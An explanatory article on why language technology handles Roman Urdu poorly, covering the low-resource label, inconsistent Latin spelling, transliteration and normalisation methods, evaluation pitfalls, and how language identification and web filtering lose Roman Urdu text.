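# Why language technology works worse for Roman Urdu and other low-resource languages

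## What are Roman Urdu and low-resource languages?

Almost all language software, including translation programs, filters for abusive posts and chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from examples of text. It works best in English and the few other languages that have plenty of text. Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little usable text, labelled data or software, however many people speak it. Many of them count Urdu, the national language of Pakistan, as low-resource. People also often type Urdu on phones and computers in Latin letters, with no official spelling to follow, which creates a second difficulty for software. Researchers call this form Roman Urdu.

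### Urdu and its two scripts

Over 246 million people speak Urdu, according to *U-MIRAGE* (Faheem, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well chatbots answer medical questions in the language. Most learned it as an additional language, with over 70 million native speakers and nearly 170 million others listed in Indiana University's *Language Information*. Its formal script is a modified Persian alphabet that runs from right to left, usually in a flowing style called Nastaliq. Speakers of Urdu and Hindi understand each other in ordinary conversation, but Hindi uses a different script, Devanagari. When both groups type in Latin letters, that difference disappears, so research on romanised Hindi is often relevant to Urdu too.

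The first mobile phones in Pakistan could not send Urdu script, so people wrote Urdu in Latin letters, and many kept doing so after Urdu-capable phones became common, the American broadcaster PRI (2013) reported. A national survey by the Gilani Research Foundation, which the news site ProPakistani covered in *Roman Urdu is Most Used Language for Sending SMS* (2009), found that 37% of people texted in Urdu with English letters and 15% in Urdu script. The technical limit has mostly gone, but Karamali (2026), in *How, When, and Why Hindi-Urdu Speakers Use the Roman Script*, describes Latin letters as ubiquitous for Hindi and Urdu online. Most participants used them, generally because they found them easier or more socially acceptable, though even many users had a low opinion of the practice.

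A short sentence shows the forms side by side:

| Form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Urdu, native script | آدمی کیا کر رہا ہے؟ |
| Roman Urdu, one spelling | Aadmi kya kar raha hai? |
| Roman Urdu, another spelling | Admi kia kar raha hai? |
| English | What is the man doing? |

Rewriting Urdu from its native script into Latin letters is transliteration, because only the letters change, while going from Urdu to English is translation. A word can have several ordinary Roman spellings. *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (Butt, Varanasi and Neumann, 2025) lists "kia", "kya" and "keeya" for "what", and *ERUPD* (Furqan, Bin Khaja and Habeeb, 2024), a collection of matched English and Roman Urdu sentences, lists "admi" and "aadmi" for "man". Those spellings alone give six ways to write a question that contains both words. Karamali found that writers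 match letters to sounds with remarkable consistency, so the variation has limits even though there is no official spelling.

Roman Urdu also contains a lot of English. One sentence in the collection by Furqan and colleagues describes a boy who wears a "neela jersey" (blue jersey) and plays football. The sentence uses Urdu grammar but keeps the English spelling of "jersey" and "football". Linguists call this mixing code-switching.

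### What a low-resource language lacks

The term "low-resource" has no agreed definition. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues, 2024) reviews 150 research papers that use it. Their criteria range from the amount of data to the number of native speakers, trained linguists and computers. The most common is a lack of labelled data, at 39.8%. Four things matter most for software, and a language can have one without the others.

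The first resource is raw text, which researchers gather into a collection called a corpus. A model can learn a good deal from it with no further preparation. The second is labelled data, which takes more work to produce because people have to attach the right answer to every example, such as "hate speech" or "not hate speech". The third is tools, the programs that do groundwork such as correcting spelling or language identification (deciding what language a text is in). The fourth is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers. Researchers need one to tell whether a system works.

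Roman Urdu has had gaps in every one of these. *A Clustering Framework for Lexical Normalization of Roman Urdu* (2020) describes an attempt to map the many spellings of a word to one standard form. The usual method trains a program on labelled pairs of nonstandard and standard spellings, but no such pairs existed, and neither did a standard word list. The multilingual translation model m2m100 did not include Roman Urdu, so Butt and colleagues had to add it. Faheem and colleagues published the first benchmark for medical questions in either form of Urdu only in March 2026.

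An influential attempt to rank languages by their resources came from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They measured two of the four things. For labelled data they counted the datasets in two large research catalogues, and for raw text they counted Wikipedia pages. The languages fell into six classes. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *Computational historical linguistics and language diversity in South Asia*, later set out where the region's languages stood in the scheme:

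| Class | Resources | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Left-Behinds | Virtually no text of any kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Several hundred in South Asia |
| 1, Scraping-Bys | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Nepali, Telugu, Kannada |
| 2, Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | 19 | 300 million | Marathi, Punjabi |
| 3, Rising Stars | Much raw text, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Urdu, Bengali, Tamil |
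| 4, Underdogs | Raw text close to the top class, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Hindi |
| 5, Winners | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

Urdu therefore stood in the upper half, one class below Hindi. The ranking dates from 2020, before chatbots, and it is crude because it rates languages without accounting for script. Wikipedia's Urdu edition uses the Perso-Arabic script, so Urdu's strong result for raw text doesn't measure how much Roman Urdu there is to learn from.

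A language with more than 200 million speakers can still be short of resources, because the number of speakers is a weak guide to how much a language has. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the language models for 6,003 languages that developers had shared on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the number of models (R² = 0.304, with both on a logarithmic scale). The slope of 0.312 implies that a language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models. For example, Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with some 31 million.

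Institutions seem to explain much of the rest. Occhini and colleagues ranked languages by number of models and found that the number falls gradually until about the 116th language and steeply after it. Almost all the languages above that point are official languages of states or international bodies, with schools, administrations and publishers that produce text. Model counts reflect developers' effort and reveal little about the models' quality, but the pattern held when the team counted benchmarks instead. The gap is also widening, as English has gained up to 50,000 models in a year while the languages at the bottom gain about four.

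Urdu has official status, so this account fits Roman Urdu better than Urdu as a whole. Newspapers, schools and formal correspondence use the native script, as Khan and Akter (2025) note in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms*. No comparable institution produces Roman Urdu in bulk. For the large official languages of South Asia, Arora and colleagues blame "data scatteredness" more than scarcity, meaning that the text exists, perhaps in abundance, but nobody has digitised, catalogued or labelled enough of it.

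### How a language model learns, and how researchers test it

A language model is a program that predicts text. It processes text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model works through a very large general body of text and predicts either the next token or one that the developers have hidden. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right tokens more likely. Pretraining doesn't require anyone to label the text, which is why raw text is so valuable. If the text covers many languages, the model can also use in one language what it learned from another, an effect called cross-lingual transfer.

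The second stage is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Butt and colleagues used both stages to build a program that converts between Roman Urdu and Urdu script. They first fine-tuned m2m100 on pairs of matching sentences from one large corpus. The model did well on sentences from that corpus but poorly on a second collection in a different style, and fine-tuning it on the second collection then made it worse on the first. So they added an extra round of pretraining, in which they hid 15% of the tokens in plain Roman Urdu text (in one version, Urdu text as well) and had the model restore them. They did this to expose the model to the range of spellings before training it on any matched pairs.

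A fair test uses examples that were not in the model's training data. This is easy to get wrong with Roman Urdu. That large corpus had been expanded by respelling 5,000 common words to make new versions of its sentences, and the test set was picked at random only afterwards. A sentence could therefore appear in the training data and again in the test with one word respelled. Butt and colleagues suspected that this had inflated earlier scores, so they divided the data again, keeping all versions of a sentence together in either the training set or the test set.

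Researchers can also prompt a chatbot without fine-tuning it. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets an instruction and a question but no worked examples. Faheem and colleagues used this method when they gave each model a medical question with four possible answers and told it to return only the letter of the correct one. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of solved examples to the request. *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu* (2026) compares zero-shot with few-shot prompting on OpenAI's models, and prompting with fine-tuning on several open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Zero-shot and fine-tuned scores should be read differently, because a zero-shot score reflects what the model learned in its earlier training, while a fine-tuned score also depends on the examples researchers supplied.

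The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. On questions with four options, blind guessing gives about 25%, so an accuracy of 30% is barely better than guessing. Accuracy also misleads when one category is much larger than another. If 95 comments in 100 are harmless, a program that labels every comment harmless is 95% accurate but misses all five harmful ones.

F1 is a partial remedy. For each category it combines the cases the program caught (hits), those it wrongly put there (false alarms) and those it failed to put there (misses):

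F1 = (2 × hits) ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose that 20 of 100 comments are hateful and 80 are harmless. A program catches 10 of the hateful comments, misses the other 10 and wrongly flags 5 harmless ones. Its accuracy is 85%. For the hateful category, F1 is 20 ÷ (20 + 5 + 10), or 0.57. For the harmless category, with 75 hits, 10 false alarms and 5 misses, it is 150 ÷ 165, or 0.91. Weighted F1 averages the two by category size, which gives 0.2 × 0.57 + 0.8 × 0.91 = 0.84. This score looks good even though the program missed half of the hateful comments. The F1 for the rare category is therefore more useful when that category is the one that matters.

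### Three comparisons to keep apart

"The model is worse in Roman Urdu" can mean that it does worse in Urdu than in English, worse in Latin letters than in native script, or worse on text as people type it than on tidy text.

The medical test by Faheem and colleagues allows comparisons between both languages and scripts because it uses the same 7,663 questions in English, Urdu script and Roman Urdu. With zero-shot prompts, GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, answered 80.8% correctly in English, 74.6% in Roman Urdu and 73.0% in Urdu script. Its scores were six to eight points lower in Urdu than in English. The difference between the two Urdu scores, known as the script gap, was under two points, in favour of Roman Urdu. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did better in Urdu script, with 68.1% correct compared with 65.8% in Roman Urdu.

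Even matched questions do not fully separate the effects of language and script. Comparing English with Urdu in native script changes both at once. The translators also kept many English medical terms, such as "panic attack", because the literal Urdu sounds unnatural. A term like "chlortetracycline" keeps its English spelling in the Roman version but is written in Urdu letters in the native version. Some of GPT-5-Nano's small advantage in Roman Urdu may therefore come from English words that had appeared in its training data.

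The difference between clean and naturally typed text is the hardest of the three to study, because most test sets contain only clean text. Faheem and colleagues' Roman Urdu questions are translations of exam-style English. Khan and Akter had GPT-5 draft the Roman Urdu sentences for their idiom test, and three native speakers then revised each one until it looked natural to them. Furqan and colleagues came closer to real use by setting up WhatsApp groups where volunteers chatted, but they mixed those messages with sentences from language models. Measuring the difference directly would require two versions of the same content, one as somebody typed it in a hurry and one tidied up. A good score on clean Roman Urdu probably overstates how well a model will handle real messages.

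## Why is inconsistent spelling hard for software?

People who know Urdu can usually read Roman Urdu in any reasonable spelling. *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2020) gives some evidence of this from the making of Dakshina, a collection of text in 12 South Asian languages. Native speakers wrote Wikipedia sentences in Latin letters, with no guidance on spelling, and annotators then converted them back into native script. On average across the languages, the restored sentences differed from the originals in about 5% of characters, and some of those differences were trivial, such as a different style of digit.

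Software did much worse than the annotators on a harder version of the task. Roark and colleagues trained three programs to convert single romanised words back into native script. For Urdu, all three got 63% to 64% of the words wrong, compared with 50% to 53% for Hindi and 32% to 35% for Telugu. The annotators had whole sentences while the programs were given one word at a time, so the comparison isn't fair. But the gap suggests that readers fill in a lot from context, because Roman spelling leaves out much of what Urdu script records.

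### How Roman spelling differs from Urdu script

Urdu has several letters for some sounds, largely because it kept the original spelling of Arabic words. Speakers pronounce four different letters as z, and they generally type z for all four. The main mergers, based on the sound groups in *A Clustering Framework for Lexical Normalization of Roman Urdu*, are these:

| Latin letter | Urdu letters behind it | What the reader can no longer see |
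|---|---|---|
| z | ز ذ ض ظ | The Urdu spelling (all four sound the same) |
| s | س ص ث | The Urdu spelling (all three sound the same) |
| t | ت ط ٹ | The Urdu spelling, and whether the t is dental or retroflex |
| d | د ڈ | Whether the d is dental or retroflex |
| r | ر ڑ | Whether the r is plain or retroflex |
| k | ک ق | A difference that some writers keep by typing q |

For a dental t the tongue touches the teeth, and for a retroflex t it curls back towards the roof of the mouth. English speakers hardly notice the difference, but in Urdu it separates words. Roman Urdu writes both sounds as "t", so "moti" can mean "pearl" (dental) or "fat" (retroflex), and any program that has to understand the text must work out which word is meant. The four Urdu letters for z cause difficulty only when a program has to write Urdu script and must choose the right one.

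Urdu script usually omits short vowels, and Roman writers put them back in different ways. *Sequence to Sequence Networks for Roman-Urdu to Urdu Transliteration* (Alam and Hussain, 2017) lists "rha", "raha" and "rahaa" as versions of one very common verb form. Some writers shorten words by leaving vowels out, so "bohut" (very) becomes "bht". Writers also drop consonants, especially h and a final n, so "samajh" (understand) becomes "samaj" and "kuton" (dogs) becomes "kuto". Sometimes the shorter form is already another word, as when "khabar" (news) loses its h and becomes "kabar" (grave).

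As a result, a single word can have dozens of spellings. The same clustering study tested its method against a hand-made database of text-message spellings, which lists 61,000 forms of 22,700 words. "Mahabbat" (love) has over 70 of them, including "muhabbat" and "mhbt". When Roark and colleagues asked annotators how they would write individual words, they collected an average of 4.2 spellings per Urdu word and 1.8 per Hindi word. Some annotators volunteered more alternatives than others, so the difference can't simply be attributed to the missing vowels. Sindhi, which also uses a Perso-Arabic script, averaged only 2.6, and Gujarati, which doesn't, averaged 4.2, the same as Urdu.

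Different words can also share a spelling. "Bahar" can mean "outside" or "spring", and "had" is both the Urdu word for "limit" and an English verb. Some of the most common Roman Urdu words are spelled like English words, including "main" (I), "to" (so, then) and "is" (this). In "main is waqt ghar ja raha hoon" (I am going home right now), two of the seven words are also English words. A program can't assume that every word is Urdu, because people do switch to English mid-sentence.

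Roman spelling is occasionally less ambiguous than Urdu script. Urdu script spells "I" and "in" the same way, میں, although their vowels differ. Roman writers often type "main" for "I" and "mein" for "in". The Urdu spelling اس can be "is" (this) or "us" (that), and the Latin vowel shows which. This helps only partly, because not everyone distinguishes "main" from "mein", and "main", "is" and "us" are also English words.

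### Why extra spellings weaken a program

A language program learns about a word from examples of its use. If writers spell the word ten different ways, the program has, on average, a tenth of the examples for each spelling.

Inconsistent spelling could keep older systems from learning a word at all. Alam and Hussain, for example, replaced every word that occurred fewer than five times in their training text with a single marker for "unknown". If a word occurs 40 times, spread evenly over ten spellings, each spelling occurs only four times. The program then replaces all ten with the marker and never learns the word, which it would have learned easily with one standard spelling. Newer models avoid this problem by breaking unfamiliar spellings into smaller tokens, but this causes others.

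Keyword search has a similar weakness. A search for "zindagi" (life) will miss "zindagee". *Roman Urdu as a Low-Resource Language* (2025) describes the first large dataset for testing search in Roman Urdu. Keyword matching found only 17% of the relevant passages in its first ten results, while a neural model trained on the dataset found 33%. The researchers produced the text by translating English into Urdu and then transliterating it by machine, so its spelling is presumably more regular than people's. Keyword search would probably do even worse on real messages.

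Ambiguous words may be as hard for text classifiers as words with varied spellings. *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu* still listed both as obstacles in 2026. Without enough context, a classifier can mistake a harmless sense of an ambiguous word for an abusive one.

### Working back from the spelling to the word

Engineers often treat the problem as one of decoding a garbled signal, and call the approach the noisy channel. They suppose that the writer had an Urdu word *u* in mind and that the "channel", here the writer's spelling habits, turned it into a Roman form *r*. The program sees only *r* and has to find the most probable *u*. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate:

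P(u | r) = P(r | u) × P(u) ÷ P(r)

P(r | u) is the chance that someone who means *u* will type *r*. P(u) is how common the Urdu word is to begin with. P(r), the overall chance of seeing that Roman form, is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking and the program can leave it out:

P(u | r) ∝ P(r | u) × P(u)

Take "bahar". The two Urdu words behind it look different in native script, باہر for "outside" and بہار for "spring". The probabilities below are invented for illustration:

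| Urdu word | Chance that the writer types "bahar" | How common the word is | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| باہر (outside) | 0.5 | 0.0008 | 0.00040 | 87% |
| بہار (spring) | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 13% |

In this example, someone who means "spring" is slightly more likely to type "bahar" than someone who means "outside", because some people spell "outside" as "baahar" or "bahir". The program still chooses "outside" because that word is eight times as common.

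If the program always chose the more common word, it would get "spring" wrong every time. To avoid this, it can replace the general frequency P(u) with the probability of the word given its neighbours. Suppose the phrase is "mausam-e-bahar" (the season of spring). After "mausam-e-", the probability of "outside" might be 0.0001 and that of "spring" 0.2. The products become 0.00005 and 0.12, so "spring" accounts for more than 99.9% of the total. Context doesn't always help this much. "Bahar ka mausam" can mean either "the season of spring" or "the weather outside", and even a native speaker would need to know what the conversation was about.

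The noisy channel suits a language like Urdu because a program can learn P(u) from ordinary native-script text, which Urdu has in reasonable quantity. It needs paired spellings, which are scarcer, only for P(r | u), and a word list is enough for that. Roark and colleagues trained their version on native-script Wikipedia text and lists of romanised words, with no matched pairs of sentences. Compared with a program that converted each word separately, it used context to cut the share of wrong words from 25% to 11% in Hindi and from 55% to 26% in Sindhi. In most of the 12 languages, it also outperformed a transformer, the more powerful kind of neural network used in today's chatbots, which they had trained on simulated romanised sentences.

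English words are still a problem. If the list of candidates contains only Urdu, the program will turn an English "had" into the Urdu word for "limit". It can also be hard to decide what counts as a mistake. One Bengali sentence in Dakshina mentions the computer command "clear", which the original leaves in Latin letters. A program that writes the word in Bengali letters is marked wrong, though few readers would mind.

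### Sorting spellings into groups

Early Roman Urdu researchers had few paired examples to learn from, so some tried to group the spellings of each word without knowing the "right" one. This is a form of normalisation, which means reducing variants to one standard form. Rafae, Qayyum and colleagues (2015) used three kinds of evidence in *An Unsupervised Method for Discovering Lexical Variations in Roman Urdu Informal Text*, and the 2020 clustering study describes the method more fully.

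To match different spellings of a word, software can start by comparing how they sound. A scheme called UrduPhone keeps the first letter of a word, drops the vowels and replaces the remaining consonants with codes for groups of similar sounds. "Zindagi", "zindagee" and "zndagi" all get the same code. UrduPhone adapts Soundex, an older scheme for English, but its codes have six characters instead of four. The longer codes distinguish words such as "mustaqbil" (future) and "mustaqil" (constant), which have the same code in Soundex.

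The method then compares the letters. In the 2020 version, the similarity of two words is the length of the longest sequence of letters they share in the same order, divided by the sum of the shorter word's length and the number of single-letter edits needed to turn one word into the other. "Zindagi" and "zindagee" share six letters, the shorter word has seven letters, and two edits separate them, so their similarity is 6 ÷ (7 + 2), or 0.67. "Zindagi" and "zameen" (earth) score only 2 ÷ (6 + 6), or 0.17.

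Finally, the method compares context, using the five words that most often come before and after each spelling. It averages the three scores, finds the most central word in each group and moves every other word to the group whose central word it most resembles. A word that isn't similar enough to any central word starts a new group. The method repeats these steps until the groups are stable.

On text messages, grouping words by sound codes alone put 92% of a word's true variants in its group, but only about half of the words in a typical group belonged there. "Doosra" (another) was grouped with the English word "desire", and "takiya" (pillow) with "tikka" (grilled meat). Adding letters and context raised the combined score, a version of F1 for groups, from 0.655 to 0.803. The same method scored about 0.95 or higher on English messages, although that test covered only 2,700 words.

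The score of 0.803 overstates how well the method works, because it covers only the roughly 12,900 words with at least five different neighbours on each side. When the researchers included words with fewer neighbours, about 51,100 words in all, the score fell to 0.637, slightly lower than without any context. Rare spellings most need normalising, but the method had the least context for them. It also did not try to separate the two meanings of "bahar" or tell Urdu "had" from English "had". A much simpler approach, which converted words by fixed rules and looked them up in an Urdu dictionary, did almost as well, scoring 0.797 on the text messages.

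### Converting whole sentences

In 2017, Alam and Hussain instead used a neural network to convert whole sentences into Urdu script. An encoder processed the Roman sentence word by word and compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder produced the Urdu sentence from that list. The network had no spelling rules, so it had to learn the conversion entirely from examples.

Alam and Hussain had difficulty finding Roman Urdu examples, collecting only 100,000 sentences from the web compared with 5.4 million in Urdu. They used a transliteration website to create matching sentences in the other script, but its output was too uniform to represent how people write. So they recruited 300 people, collected 100 spellings for each of 5,000 common words, and substituted those spellings into the sentences in proportion to how often people had given them. This turned about 113,000 sentence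 pairs into 5.3 million, though they trained the network on a set of about 100,000.

The network scored 48.6 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words in the output also appear in a reference answer. A website had produced many of the reference answers, so the score partly measures agreement with another program. Performance dropped sharply in sentences of more than ten words, probably because a fixed-length list of numbers can hold only so much information. The network could sometimes use context to guess the right word behind a misspelling, but it could produce only words from its own vocabulary. Alam and Hussain saw this limit as an advantage because it prevented nonsense words, but it also prevented the network from spelling unfamiliar names.

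Transformers removed the bottleneck, because their decoder can use every part of the input as it generates output. In 2025, Butt and colleagues adapted one, the translation model m2m100, to Roman Urdu. They trained and tested it on a large parallel corpus, whose makers had used the same respelling technique, and on the Urdu part of Dakshina. Its best scores on a character-level version of BLEU were 96.37 for converting Urdu script to Roman Urdu and 97.44 for the reverse. They reported that it did better than earlier recurrent networks and a model from OpenAI's GPT-4o family.

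These scores count characters, so they are not comparable with the 48.6 from 2017, which counted words. Character scores are naturally higher. If a sentence has ten words of five letters each and one letter is wrong, 98% of its letters are right but only 90% of its words.

The newer evaluation is still more trustworthy than earlier ones. Butt and colleagues kept respelled copies of test sentences out of the training data. They also added a second corpus, Dakshina, because earlier tests had stayed within one corpus, where a program can do well by learning patterns specific to that corpus.

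Even so, scores on real messages would probably be below 97%. For the large corpus, people supplied spellings for isolated words, and a program then inserted them into sentences. Dakshina contains encyclopedia sentences that annotators copied out in Latin letters. Neither has the abbreviations and typing errors of hurried messages. The score of 96.37 for writing Roman Urdu is also suspiciously high, because a program loses points if it writes "kia" where the reference has the equally good "kya". The program probably learned from text whose spelling is much more regular than in people's own writing.

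Related languages have the same shortage. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) presents 2.7 million pairs for converting those two languages between scripts, but notes that no large, well-organised corpus captures the spellings people actually use. Synthetic text can partly make up for this. In *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025), Benton, Gutkin and colleagues got better results in telling romanised languages apart by training on synthetic text with realistic spelling variation. A converter that could handle real messages would also help other software, for example by putting the messages into native script before a program classifies them.

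### How much accuracy does variation cost?

The most direct estimate for Roman Urdu comes from part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. *Part of speech (POS) tagging in Roman Urdu* (2025) describes a large labelled dataset and a tagger trained for the task. The tagger was 96% accurate on a test set without spelling variation and 86% accurate on one with it.

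The ten-point drop means that errors rose from 4 words in 100 to 14. If errors were independent, the tagger would label every word correctly in about 66% of ten-word sentences without spelling variation, but in only 22% with it. Programs that rely on the tags, for example to work out who did what to whom, would then have at least one wrong tag to work with in most sentences of that length.

This is good evidence that spelling variation alone harms performance, since both tests used the same language, script, task and tagger. The size of the effect is less certain because the test sets were different, and one may have contained harder sentences. The loss also depends on how many spelling variants the researchers included, so it could be larger or smaller in private messages.

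The same study tried general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o's best accuracy was 53.78%, after the researchers had shown it some solved examples. This poor result doesn't measure how much Roman Urdu GPT-4o understood, because a model can understand a sentence and still choose a different label. Tagging schemes involve many arbitrary conventions about how to label particular words. The specialised tagger had learned them from a large set of labelled text, while GPT-4o had to pick them up from a handful of examples.

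Applying the figure to current models, which are several generations newer, would be a bigger mistake. Some indirect evidence suggests that they handle Roman spelling better. In 2025, Khan and Akter used GPT-5 to write the first draft of their Roman Urdu idiom test, although native speakers revised the draft and Khan and Akter discarded any entries the speakers could not agree on.

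## Why is there so little Roman Urdu data, especially from social media?

People type Roman Urdu every day, but very little of it reaches the datasets that developers use to train language software. In Alam and Hussain's web search, sentences in Urdu script outnumbered those in Roman Urdu by more than 50 to one. Much Roman Urdu is in private messages, which researchers can't collect. Public posts go through a series of programs and human checks, each of which removes some of them.

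WhatsApp encrypts messages, so only the people in a chat can read a Roman Urdu message such as "main to so gaya" (I fell asleep). Researchers can instead recruit volunteers, as Furqan and colleagues did with two WhatsApp groups, one for Roman Urdu and one for English. Most of their volunteers were students who often used both languages, so the chats may not be typical.

Even if the message is public, a crawler (a program that follows links and saves pages) still has to reach it. Many web corpora start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which website owners state what crawlers may not fetch, and large social media sites generally use it to keep crawlers out. Until March 2025, Common Crawl also cut off each page after one mebibyte (about a million characters of code and text), as its engineer Thom Vaughan notes, so a very long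 comment thread could lose its later comments.

Even text in Urdu script is scarce on the open web. Sketch Engine's *urTenTen*, a corpus of Urdu web pages from 2021, has 329 million words, although the target for its family of corpora is over 10 billion per language. The largest websites supply 88% of its text. *FineWeb2* (2025), a much larger collection for training language models, has 51 billion words of Vietnamese, which has far fewer speakers than Urdu. This comparison is only rough because the two projects collected text differently.

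### How software decides what language a text is in

After saving a page, developers need to know its language. Common Crawl uses a program called CLD2, which recognises 160 languages and can assign up to three to a page. Programs like this usually look at short sequences of characters. The word "nahi" (not), for example, contains "nah" and "ahi". During training, the program learns how strongly each sequence points to each language. In simplified form, the score for a language *L* is the sum of the weights of all the sequences *g* in the text:

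score(L) = Σ w(L, g)

The program then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(L) = e^score(L) ÷ Σ e^score(k), where *k* runs over every language the program knows

This works very well when languages have different scripts. Urdu and Hindi share no letters in their native scripts, so a single character is often enough to tell them apart. When both are written in Latin letters, they share the whole alphabet and most everyday words. Benton and colleagues give the example of a word for "complete", which people spell "sampoorn", "samporan", "sampuran" or "sumpoorn" in both languages.

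Developers usually keep a text only if a language-identification program assigns a high probability to one language. Suppose the program gives a Roman Urdu sentence a probability of 0.48 for Urdu, 0.41 for Hindi and 0.11 for Punjabi. The top result is correct, but a developer who requires at least 0.7 will discard the sentence. Losing this text makes later programs worse, because developers often train them on text that earlier programs filtered.

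Strict filtering makes sense when a language is rare in the data, because even a low error rate can produce more false matches than real ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million lines of web text are Roman Urdu. A program finds 650 of them and wrongly labels 0.1% of the other lines as Roman Urdu. That produces about 1,000 false matches, so most of the text labelled Roman Urdu is something else. A higher threshold makes the collection cleaner but removes more of the genuine text.

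### How often it gets romanised text wrong

Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan (2023), in *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam*, presented the first program for identifying romanised Indian languages and a test for it. The best systems were nearly 99% accurate on native scripts, but only about 80% on romanised text in 20 languages. In 2025 Benton and colleagues raised accuracy on romanised text to 92%, mainly by training on text with more varied spelling.

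Urdu remained the hardest of the 11 languages for which they published separate results. The table gives the share of sentences in each language that the program labelled correctly, a measure called recall:

| Romanised language | Training text with uniform spelling | Varied spelling added |
|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 42.8% | 64.6% |
| Hindi | 59.9% | 85.7% |
| Sindhi | 69.8% | 86.2% |
| Punjabi | 86.5% | 92.9% |
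| Telugu | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| Kannada | 96.1% | 96.7% |

Even the better program missed more than a third of the Urdu. Hindi and Urdu were often confused with each other, and Urdu with Sindhi, while Telugu and Kannada, which belong to a different language family, were easy to recognise. The better program labelled as Hindi a sentence that begins "1819 mein venezuela aur granada ne mil kar jamhooriya banayi" (in 1819 Venezuela and Granada together formed a republic), though a reader would probably recognise "jamhooriya" (republic) as Urdu.

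These figures are probably optimistic for social media. The test sentences came from Wikipedia, and people had copied them out in Latin letters. The program also chose among only 11 languages, all South Asian, so English was not an option.

Short texts were much harder than long ones. The examples that both programs got wrong had a median of 3 words and 20 characters, compared with 12 words and 90 characters for those both got right. Many of the failures contained English or people's names. Three of the four words in "Main to so gaya" are spelled like English words, so a program that does know English could easily mistake it for bad English.

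The message would be the same in Hindi, so in this case there is no right answer. Hindi and Urdu differ most in formal vocabulary, which casual messages often lack. In *Distinguishing Romanized Hindi from Romanized Urdu*, Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023) still give a reason to treat them as separate languages when they are written in Latin letters. There may be more romanised Hindi than Urdu, so a phone keyboard trained on the mixture would tend to suggest Hindi words to people writing Urdu.

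Some collections have merged romanised Hindi and Urdu by accident. mC4, a large multilingual web corpus, was apparently built using a language identifier called CLD3, which had labels for romanised text in only six languages, including Hindi but not Urdu. Nielsen and colleagues therefore expected some of mC4's "romanised Hindi" to be Urdu.

Separating Hindi from Urdu afterwards is difficult. The team asked linguists for 147 pairs of words that differ between the languages, such as Hindi "urja" and Urdu "tawanai" (energy). They labelled mC4 sentences according to which of these words appeared and trained a simple classifier on the result. It was 49% accurate, no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 83% when they instead trained the classifier on new text that a language model had written around the same words.

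Missing labels can make Roman Urdu look rarer than it is. MADLAD-400, another web corpus, has 22.6 million sentences of romanised Hindi in its less strictly filtered version and none of romanised Urdu. GlotCC, whose developers used a language identifier that does have a label for romanised Urdu, has 84,600 sentences of it, more than it has for any other romanised South Asian language that Benton and colleagues counted. Some of this text isn't Urdu, since one of the three "Urdu" examples they print is an English "Click here" followed by a YouTube link.

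The language of ordinary web text is hard to identify even without romanisation. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label web text in 109 languages and tested eight popular language identification programs on it. GlotLID, one of the best, had an average F1 of 96.5 on professionally translated sentences but only 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it covers. They didn't score romanised text separately because they removed script information from the labels to make the programs comparable.

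Large language models are an expensive alternative. On 76 widely supported languages, OpenAI's GPT-5 used vastly more computing power than GlotLID but scored lower, at 91.8 versus 93.5. Newer models may well be better, but running one on billions of web pages would still cost far more than running a small classifier.

### What filtering and labelling remove

After language identification, developers remove text that looks like junk. Rules that work for English can easily fail for other languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, for example, dropped lines of under ten characters and lines that a program identified as English. They had to exempt five languages, including Irish Gaelic and Nigerian Pidgin, from the English filter because the program misclassified too much genuine text as English. The same filter could also remove genuine Roman Urdu.

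Some projects deliberately remove Latin letters. *Celebrity Profiling on Short Urdu Text using Twitter Followers' Feed* (2025) describes building a corpus of tweets by keeping only Urdu and deleting "special characters and alphabets", which apparently means Latin letters. If so, a tweet that mixed both scripts would have lost its Roman Urdu and English. Researchers who want Roman Urdu often remove emojis and punctuation, which can show whether a message is angry or joking.

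Developers also delete duplicates so that a model isn't trained on the same text thousands of times. When spelling is unstable, this can reduce a greeting that thousands of people typed identically to one copy, even though its frequency is real information about the language. It can also miss a copied joke if a few words have been respelled.

To make labelled data, people then have to read what is left, and most of it turns out to be unusable. Moin Khan, Khurram Shahzad and Kamran Malik collected more than 90,000 tweets for their 2021 hate-speech corpus, HS-RU-20, and picked out 5,000 in Roman Urdu by hand. The later RU-EN Emotion corpus, for detecting emotions in mixed Roman Urdu and English, began with 400,000 sentences from three social media platforms and ended with 20,000, so both projects kept only about one text in 20.

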